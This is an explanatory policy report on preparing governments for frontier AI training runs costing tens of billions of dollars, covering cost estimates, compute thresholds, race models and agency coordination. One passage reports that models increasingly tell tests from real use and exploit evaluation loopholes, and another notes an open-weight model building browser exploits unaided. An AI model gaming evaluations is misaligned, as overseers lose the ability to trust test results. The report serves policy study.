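# How governments can prepare for AI training runs costing tens of billions of dollars

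## What a frontier training run is and what tens of billions of dollars buy

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model by adjusting its internal numbers using data or practice tasks. A frontier training run aims to produce a model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Only a handful of companies, most of them American, carry out such runs. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Their runs use very large numbers of specialised chips for months, and a single site housing those chips can cost more than $30 billion. Governments take an interest because so few companies can afford such runs, and because an accident or theft could do harm well beyond the company.

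### From data to a released model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". The algorithm determines which operations the chips perform on the data. Training produces a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and carry it out on a cluster, which is any set of chips that works as one system.

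Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts, piece by piece, what comes next in vast amounts of text and other data, much of it from the internet. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Pretraining produces a model with broad knowledge but little skill at completing tasks. Reinforcement learning improves that skill. The model attempts practice tasks, such as fixing a faulty program. A grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes to generating the attempts, which means running the model (inference). Chips do less useful arithmetic per second during inference than during pretraining.

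Before a developer commits to the training run that produces a named model, its researchers do many other runs to test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models that are never released. They do this because a developer wants to be sure of its algorithm before it commits to the large run, according to Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* xAI's Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements its competitors had.

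A developer usually uses a finished model internally first, to write code and help with research. This internal deployment can begin well before release, when the developer gives customers access through an app or a programming interface, or publishes the weights. Research, internal use and customer use then share the same chips.

### The companies and governments behind a cluster

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The chips come mainly from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and Broadcom supplies Google's TPU chips.

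Much of the money comes from lenders who have no part in AI research. In November 2025 Anthropic, then earning less than $9 billion a year, announced a $50 billion building plan, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces how others paid for it. Investors led by funds that Apollo manages agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company whose only purpose is to buy more than a gigawatt of TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic defaults. Lenders of the remaining $4.5 billion, who have no such promise and are repaid last, charge 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. The buildings have separate owners. Developers borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five data centres for Fluidstack, which rents the space and supplies it to Anthropic, and Google guarantees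 part of Fluidstack's rent. The firm that trains a model, the owner of its chips and the owner of the building can therefore be three different parties.

Power suppliers and host governments largely determine where such sites can go. US companies favour states like Texas, which have plentiful natural gas and lighter permitting, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Most US states also exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. Outside the United States and China, generating capacity is also a limit. Thirty gigawatts of AI data centres would take up about a quarter of Japan's capacity, half of France's and 90% of Britain's.

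### Three costs that share a name

"The cost of training" can mean the cost of the final run, of a year of research computing, or of building a cluster. These amounts differ by a factor of ten or more.

Analysts calculate the cost of the final run by adding the electricity it uses to the value that the chips and servers lose while the run occupies them. They leave out the trial runs that prepare for it. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated this cost for 45 models and found it had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). They expected the largest runs to pass $1 billion by 2027. The most expensive run with a full public estimate is that of Grok 4, from July 2025. Epoch AI puts it at 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and $490 million, but warns that the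 estimate relies largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the highest cost in Epoch's database over time. In July 2026 it was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. The database covers only some models, and information on closed models has been thin since early 2025, so it may well be missing a more expensive run.

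Research compute spending covers final training runs and all the experiments around them. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. Figures from when two much smaller Chinese developers listed their shares in Hong Kong show a similar pattern, with final runs taking 12.3% of research compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. These figures cover only three companies and have wide error bars.

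Spending has since risen steeply. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, of which at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The company's compute bill for the third quarter alone was $9.9 billion. If research kept its two-thirds share, Anthropic was spending on it at an annual rate of about $26 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, including the compute used to serve customers. Even if only half of that went to research, OpenAI would spend $25 billion on it.

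These totals also allow a rough estimate of the missing final-run costs. If Anthropic spends a tenth of its research compute on final runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, those runs together cost about $2.6 billion a year, spread over several models. A single $10 billion run would take nearly 40% of the research compute budget. It is therefore plausible that some final runs now cost more than $1 billion, but not that any cost tens of billions.

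Building the cluster is the largest cost. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Epoch AI has also given figures of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power and closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power, computing power equal to roughly 700,000 H100 chips, and a capital cost of $35 billion.

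In late 2026, the cost of a cluster has reached tens of billions of dollars, and so has the cost of a year's research compute for the biggest spenders. No public estimate puts a final run anywhere near that level, largely because a cluster outlives any one run and each run is charged only part of its cost. Epoch AI spread the price of a one-gigawatt site over the life of its equipment, added running costs, and arrived at about $8.5 billion a year, or $13 billion if the servers last only three years. At the lower figure, a run that filled the site for four months would cost about $2.8 billion, well under a tenth of what the site cost to build.

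Companies plan to spend far more on further building. For 2026 alone, Amazon planned $200 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion (Fortune, 2026), though not all of it is for AI. OpenAI had announced more than $1 trillion of infrastructure obligations by November 2025 (WTOP News, *Anthropic, Microsoft announce new AI data center projects*, 2025). Anthropic has commitments of $895.4 billion, about half of which is due before December 2030 (The Tribune, *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, 2026) and $70 billion within twelve months (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*).

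These sums are a poor guide to the cost of future training runs. They cover serving customers as well as research, and some may never have to be paid. Anthropic can leave its contract with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027, but it owes Amazon and Google minimum payments whether or not it uses the chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described these commitments as a gamble, because a data centre takes one to two years to build or reserve and a company has to order it long before it knows what its revenue will be.

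### Amodei's 2024 forecast

Amodei also made the best-known prediction about the cost of training. In April 2024, according to The Decoder, he said that current models cost around $100 million to train, give or take a factor of two or three, and that models then in training cost closer to $1 billion. He expected costs of $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. A few months later, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway*, he expected $10 billion or even $100 billion in 2025, 2026 or "maybe 2027".

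Amodei did not say whether his forecast referred to the cost of a final training run or of all the computing that goes into developing models. The forecast was too high for final runs. Grok 4 cost about a twentieth of $10 billion, and if costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year from there, a $10 billion run would arrive around the end of 2028 and a $20 billion run in the autumn of 2029. For all development computing, the forecast was about right for OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers spent the money roughly on his schedule, but most of it went to experiments and reinforcement learning trials rather than to the one enormous run that a simple reading of his words would suggest.

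### What $20 billion would buy

Denain and Wu convert between money and computation with a short formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Suppose a developer spends $20 billion on one training run and rents H100 chips at $2 an hour. That buys 10 billion chip-hours. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. If it reaches 40% of that speed in practice, known as 40% utilisation, each chip-hour yields about 1.4 × 10^18 operations (FLOP) and the whole run about 1.4 × 10^28. That is about 28 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and far above the thresholds at which legal duties begin, which are 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in California.

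Four months have about 2,920 hours, so finishing in that time would take 3.4 million H100 chips, each drawing up to 700 watts. In its estimate for Grok 4, Epoch multiplied the chips' power by 2.03 to account for the other hardware around them and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion. The same multipliers give this cluster a peak demand of 5.8 gigawatts. Average demand would be about three quarters of that, and the electricity would cost around $1 billion at typical US industrial prices.

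Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of AI chips rose about 30% during the year, which would raise a price of $2.00 to $2.60. Nvidia's GB200 systems, which are newer than the H100, pack 72 chips into a rack that draws about 130 kilowatts, and each chip has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second. A gigawatt of these systems costs its owner $8.5 billion a year, or about $1.75 per chip-hour.

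| $20 billion spent on one four-month run | H100, rented at $2.00 | H100, rented at $2.60 | GB200, at owner's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 10 billion | 7.7 billion | 11.4 billion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.4 × 10^28 | 1.1 × 10^28 | 4.1 × 10^28 |
| Chips needed | 3.4 million | 2.6 million | 3.9 million |
| Peak power, with cooling | 5.8 GW | 4.5 GW | 8.0 GW |

A developer that rents GB200s would get less than the last column shows, because the cloud company adds its margin. For a developer that owns them, the original 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP would cost only about $7 billion and need 1.4 million chips and 2.8 gigawatts. The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If it continues at that pace from Grok 4, it will reach 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP in the second half of 2027, about two years before the cost trend reaches $20 billion.

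The 40% utilisation is high. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. If half of the $20 billion went to reinforcement learning at 10% and the rest stayed at 40%, the H100 run at $2 an hour would fall to about 9 × 10^27 FLOP. Using shorter, less precise numbers would raise the total, because in their calculations it makes the same chip about 50% faster.

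On any of these assumptions, the run would strain existing infrastructure. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.9 gigawatts and 1.7 million H100-equivalents for research and customers combined, half the number of chips in the first column. A 5.8-gigawatt run would fill five sites the size of New Carlisle, so a developer would probably have to spread it over several places. Microsoft is already building for this, with a high-speed network that will connect its data centre in Atlanta to another in Wisconsin so that the two can work as one machine.

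## What grows with the size of a run and which coordination problems follow

Compared with Grok 4's training run, one costing tens of billions of dollars would need far more electricity and leave the developer with more money to earn back. Its buildings would be harder to hide, and fewer competitors could afford to match it. Officials would know less about what the finished model could do, a thief would gain more by copying it, and foreign governments would watch it more closely. Having few developers and conspicuous buildings makes governing easier, but most of the other changes make it harder, as does the speed at which cheaper models catch up.

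### Money, electricity and buildings

Anthropic's compute spending has reached nearly $10 billion a quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. It is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the hardware for the largest single cluster could cost $200 billion by 2030 if past trends hold, $30 billion if investment stalls, and $1 trillion if it booms.

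Such sums create pressure to release a model soon after training ends. A one-gigawatt site costs its owner about $700 million a month, whether or not customers can use the model trained there. The chips can do other work during a delay, so the larger loss comes from releasing late. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest this may be because companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition and better technology push the price down. A developer that waits three months for a government test could lose much of that premium to a competitor.

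Electricity demand grows with the run too, though more slowly than computation, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. The $20 billion run on H100 chips would draw 5.8 gigawatts at its peak and use about 12.7 terawatt-hours in four months, some 40 times as much as training Grok 4 did. Many developers are expanding at once. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity the world adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's researchers lowered their investment assumptions after finding that all their projected training runs together would need an implausibly large amount of power in 2030.

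This dependence on power is partly an advantage for governments. A developer needs permits and usually a grid connection long before it can start training, so officials get early notice and a chance to set conditions. But they also have to decide whether a data centre, a factory or a new housing estate gets the next available gigawatt, and who pays for the power lines.

Sites of this size are also hard to hide, but the training runs inside them are not much easier to detect than smaller runs. In November 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Intelligence agencies can probably make better estimates. A building and its power supply indicate how much computation the chips could do, but not whether they are training a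 new model or answering customers' questions. A developer can also split one run between distant sites.

### Few developers, and models that are hard to assess

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues, so two governments have jurisdiction over roughly four fifths of it. In a typical past year, Epoch AI counted three models trained with more than a tenth as much compute as the largest. It projected 11 such models for 2030 if trends hold, with a range of 3 to 56 across its scenarios. Officials can know three or even eleven developers by name, visit their sites and call their executives in an emergency.

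A fixed legal threshold becomes less selective over time. In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The forecast left out further versions trained from the same base model, so a law could cover more models than that. A government that wants to concentrate on the largest runs will have to raise its threshold as they grow; otherwise it will need enough staff to oversee hundreds of models.

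Developers can calculate a run's FLOP in advance, but they can't predict exactly what the finished model will be able to do. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. That was above the trend and five points above the previous record. Epoch AI has measured gains of 14 points a year since late 2024, so five points is about four months of progress. A high score is also an uncertain guide to practical ability. When Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own work, none met its standard for employees.

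Testers could also miss a dangerous capability before release because models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. A much larger run would probably make the dilemma worse, because the new model would be less like anything people had already used and its developer would have more money at stake in a favourable result.

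### What a thief or a rival state would gain

The cost of a training run grows much faster than the difficulty of carrying away the weights it produces. Developers of closed models do not publish the size of their weights, but the weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. They would fit on an ordinary portable hard drive, but running the model takes at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and more to serve many users. Stolen weights of that size are therefore worth more to a state or a large company than to a lone criminal.

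A competitor can also get some of the benefit without breaking in, through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. It can get those outputs as a customer. In late July 2026, less than a week after Kimi K3 came out, the White House stepped up accusations that Chinese firms had improperly distilled American models. It also hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models, according to *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT. About 235 companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, soon signed a letter against restricting open models.

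Foreign governments have reasons to care about large runs even if nobody steals anything. China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030 and supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai through measures that include a state fund of about $8 billion, @IT reports. American officials respond to that ambition when they make rules at home. After the release of Kimi K3, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Officials can thus use a rival's progress to argue against domestic safety rules, regardless of what those rules would achieve.

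### How long control of the largest runs lasts

Much cheaper models can usually soon match what only the largest run can produce today. Roodman and Bye calculated the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could answer PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy for 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

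Thirteenfold is a rough figure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. All of them concern the price of using a model, which companies may subsidise. They do not show that the cost of training an equally good model falls at the same rate.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are better evidence of how soon other developers can train an equivalent. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that on 3 December 2026 the best of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found a longer lag on hacking tasks. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match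 frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, put that lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Models small enough for one server are further behind, and those that run on a single consumer graphics chip are up to a year behind.

These followers can already do harm. In an Epoch AI experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users to build working attacks on six recent versions of the browser. It built them without human help, for about $1,000 each.

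Control of the largest runs therefore gives a government time, probably between three and seven months at present, to fix vulnerable software or prepare hospitals before anyone can download the same capability. Officials who see models before release may have somewhat longer, since, as Raschka notes, companies may reach a given score privately before they do so in public. However, holding a model back uses up part of the lead. If officials keep a new model off the market for two months of tests, a competitor that was 93 days behind needs only one more month to catch up. The delay would also hold back a competitor that depended on distilling the new model, but outsiders do not know how much the best open-weight developers rely on distillation.

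### A model of developers who cut safety

Short leads and large debts give each developer a reason to save time on precautions, even if all of them would prefer a slower and safer race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

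A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team regards another's success as no better than a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much a team can gain by being reckless, compared with being more capable. At μ = 1, dropping all precautions improves a team's score as much as moving from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

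Suppose that μ = 1 and *e* = 1, and that two teams are competing without knowing their own capability or each other's. Both choose the same safety level, *s*, so each wins half the time. If one team lowers *s* by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. A win is worth *s* to it, so it gains 0.01 × *s*. But the risk of disaster also rises by 0.01 in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which reduces its expected value by 0.005. Cutting safety therefore benefits a team as long as *s* is above 0.5, so both teams end up at 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%.

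Now suppose everyone knows that the two teams' capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5. The stronger team can be sure of winning only if its safety level is 0.3 or lower. At 0.3 its score is 0.5, which the weaker team could match only by taking no precautions. If the stronger team chose 0.4, its score would fall to 0.4, and the weaker team could win with a safety level just under 0.1. With *e* = 1 the weaker team would take that risk, because losing is worth nothing to it. The stronger team therefore chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities, the chance is 67%.

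The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for other cases:

| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The risk is lower when there is less enmity between teams and when skill matters more than haste in developing the technology. Adding teams usually raises the risk. But when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can lower it, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, including their own, because they could use that knowledge to judge when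 a gamble is worthwhile.

In the same model, if a government required both teams to keep *s* at 0.9 or above, each would give up the same amount of speed, the stronger would still win, and the risk of disaster would fall to 10%. If the rule bound only the stronger team, whose capability is 0.8 in the example, that team's score would drop to −0.1 and the weaker team could win with a safety level just under 0.6. The risk would still fall, from 70% to about 40%, but the less careful team would win. A government that feared the rival's success as much as a disaster would see no benefit in the one-sided rule, which helps to explain why states are reluctant to restrain only their own companies.

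### Luck, secrecy and close races

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They consider two states, and write *k* for each one's capability minus its safety level. The chance that state 1 wins is

exp(*m* × *k*₁) ÷ [exp(*m* × *k*₁) + exp(*m* × *k*₂)]

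The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. If state 1 leads by 0.2, it wins 55% of the time at *m* = 1, 77% at *m* = 6 and 98% at *m* = 20.

Disaster generally becomes more likely as *m* rises, because a small cut in safety then improves the odds of winning by more. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this pattern in the making of the atomic bomb. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, American officials could forecast fairly well when a bomb would be ready. They greatly increased spending and later went ahead with the first test, although some project physicists had feared that it might ignite the atmosphere.

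In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, information about capabilities can raise or lower the risk. Two states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but both cut safety to get ahead if they learn they are close. In the main example, where μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous above it. The difference can be small even in a very decisive race. With the same μ and enmity and no luck, the model's formulas put the risk at 49% under both public knowledge and secrecy.

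The Cold War offers an example of each effect. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so accurate information might have prevented much of the race. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States sped up its delayed satellite programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model and concede that decisiveness is hard to measure, so the cases show that the mechanism is plausible but not how strong it is.

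### Do the models fit today's companies?

The assumption of a single winner fits the evidence badly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another in March 2026 in a ranking based on users' votes. With a gap that size, users would prefer the first company's model to the fourth's only about 53% of the time. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top of Epoch AI's index, and Google was closer to them than at any time since February. Fable 5.2 then took its five-point lead, but within about a week GPT-6.2 Astra had joined it in the top two. Companies that fall behind for a few months keep their customers and try again.

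In the terms of Emery-Xu and colleagues, the commercial race has low decisiveness, which favours openness about capabilities. That could change if AI takes over most AI research and each improvement speeds up the next, because a lead of a few months might then become impossible to close. Disclosures that calm competitors in 2026 could later show them that they are close enough to gamble. A government could guard against this by requiring companies to report to it in detail and deciding separately what to publish.

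Enmity between companies is probably well below 1. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic but also earns money as its supplier, so it is unlikely to consider Anthropic's success as bad as a catastrophe. Enmity between the American and Chinese governments is presumably higher, so the more alarming rows of the table apply better to states than to companies.

Two other assumptions make the models too optimistic. First, the basic versions assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but every leading company releases powerful AI systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when the loser's carelessness also adds to the danger, both sides take fewer precautions, since each receives only part of the benefit of its own care. Second, the models count a disaster as a total loss for whoever causes it. A company's shareholders can lose no more than they invested, and an accident may mainly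 harm people outside the company, so the company may have less incentive to be careful than the models imply.

Not every precaution slows a developer down. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it safer and easier to sell, while waiting for outside tests mostly adds delay. The percentages are best treated as illustrations. The most useful guidance for officials is the direction of the effects: competition is most dangerous where a small lead decides the outcome, rivals fear each other's success, and precautions take time that a competitor can use.

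### Problems among officials, agencies and states

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, describes a coordination failure using five conditions: there are several independent actors; each faces a choice that can harm others; each does better by going ahead than by holding back, whatever the others do; all would be better off if everyone held back; and nobody can easily enforce restraint. A government can enforce restraint on companies in its territory, but only if it knows what they are doing and its agencies act together.

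A developer sees its internal models, failed tests and near misses months before officials do, if officials ever hear of them, and it has an interest in presenting them favourably. Other parties hold other information about the run. The chip owner knows how much hardware it has leased, the utility knows how much power the site draws, and lenders have seen the financial plans, though none of them needs to know what the model can do. Officials who rely on the developer alone cannot easily check its account.

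Several agencies share responsibility for the same run. In the United States, the Commerce Department contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, and the bureau that controls chip exports. Federal and state regulators oversee the electricity system, the FBI investigates theft, and intelligence agencies follow foreign programmes. An energy official may speed up a site that a security official considers poorly protected, or two agencies may each assume the other has tested a model. In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the largest models, while national authorities handle most energy and planning decisions.

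States cannot easily trust one another's promises to limit training, because the same chips can serve customers one week and train a model the next. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that what one state considers reasonable hedging can also look like aggression to another. A state might build a large government cluster as insurance against a rival's breakthrough, but the rival might see a bid for dominance and build its own, or in extreme cases consider an attack. But hostility does not always lead to a race. In the model of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the state is not very capable.

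Regions and countries also compete for data centres. If one US state asks a developer for stronger security or a contribution to new power lines, another can offer a sales-tax exemption and a faster permit. The developer can use each offer to bargain with the other state, and hosts may all drop conditions that every one of them would like to impose. National minimum standards would solve this within a country. The same bargaining could continue between countries, though a shortage of power limits how many can make a credible offer.

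The table matches each variable with the problem it creates and the bodies that would have to deal with it.

| What changes | Problem it creates | Who must be ready |
|---|---|---|
| More capital at stake | Developers cut tests to release sooner; lenders and investors also lose from delay | Regulators able to set the same minimum for all developers; financial supervisors |
| Higher electricity demand | Developers compete with other users for power, and regions outbid each other for sites | Energy regulators, grid operators, regional and national governments |
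| More visible sites | Officials and attackers can find the building, but the building does not reveal what the chips compute | CAISI and its foreign counterparts, intelligence agencies, cloud companies |
| Few developers near the frontier | Oversight is easier, but officials depend on a handful of companies for information | AI regulators with inspection powers and expert staff |
| Uncertainty about the finished model | Companies know more than officials, and tests can miss dangerous abilities | CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office, developers' own test teams |
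| Greater value to a thief | One company's weak security can hand a rival a model that cost billions | Developers, data-centre owners, the FBI and other security services |
| Stronger interest of foreign states | Each state doubts the other's restraint and may read precautions as threats | Foreign and defence ministries, intelligence agencies, heads of government |
| Falling costs and a short open-weight lag | A dangerous ability spreads within months, beyond the few companies under supervision | Cyber-defence and health agencies, software makers, operators of hospitals and power grids |

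## Finding out which large runs are under way

A developer plans a large training run months before it starts, so officials can learn of it early if the law requires a report. Legislators have to decide which developers must report, what they must disclose and when, and how officials will verify the reports. Foreign developers may have no duty to report, so governments look for their runs by studying satellite images, tracking chip sales and spying. Of the laws discussed here, the EU's comes closest to requiring notice before training begins, while California's and New York's mostly require disclosure at release. None of them requires developers to report how they divide their compute or how much of their research is done by AI.

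### What should trigger a report

Most frontier AI laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training FLOP above which legal duties apply. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two figures.

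Compute is a convenient trigger because developers know the figure before training starts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept any estimate within a 30% margin of error. Developers can calculate compute from chip-hours, peak speed and utilisation, as in Denain and Wu's cost formula. For many language models, they can instead multiply the number of weights by the number of text fragments in the training data, then by six.

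In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the company instead of the model. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research last year or plans to spend that much this year. A law could also apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability in tests.

The $20 billion run on H100 chips would use 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, which is 1,400 times the EU threshold and 140 times California's. At a steady pace, it would pass the EU threshold after about two hours and California's within a day. But a company could instead spend the $20 billion on 200 separate runs of $100 million, each using about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Or it could keep one very large model for internal use and sell only a small model distilled from it, whose own training might cost less than $14 million.

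| Trigger | One $20 billion run | 200 separate runs | Large internal model, small distilled product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | Applies | Applies to each model on the EU market | Product can stay below; internal model may be exempt |
| 10^26 FLOP (California, New York) | Applies | Does not apply | Applies to the internal model only |
| $500 million revenue, if used alone | Applies, except to a start-up without sales | Same | Same |
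| $1 billion research spending | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Measured capability | Applies only after testing | Applies only to models that someone tests | Depends on the developer testing its internal model and reporting the result |

### How compute thresholds fail

The EU and California both count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but FLOP are a poor measure of what it achieves. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering. It beat other frontier models at mathematics and coding. The much smaller o1-mini also beat many of them, though training o1-mini almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP. The Commission's formula also multiplies by utilisation, so a dollar spent on reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation adds only a quarter as many FLOP as a dollar spent on pretraining at 40%.

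A larger gap is that no training threshold counts inference, the computing a model uses to answer questions. Reasoning models usually do better with more computing time per question. A developer could spend $5 billion on training and $15 billion on running the result, and the legal total would include only the $5 billion. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that regulators could once predict roughly what a model would do from the scale of its pretraining. That prediction becomes less reliable as more of the gains come from reasoning.

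When a company sells a distilled model, most of the computation behind it went into the larger model it was distilled from. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer must count the compute used to generate private training data for the smaller model, but not the compute used to train the larger one. The larger model may also fall outside the Act if the company never sells it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. Lawyers could argue over whether distillation meets that test.

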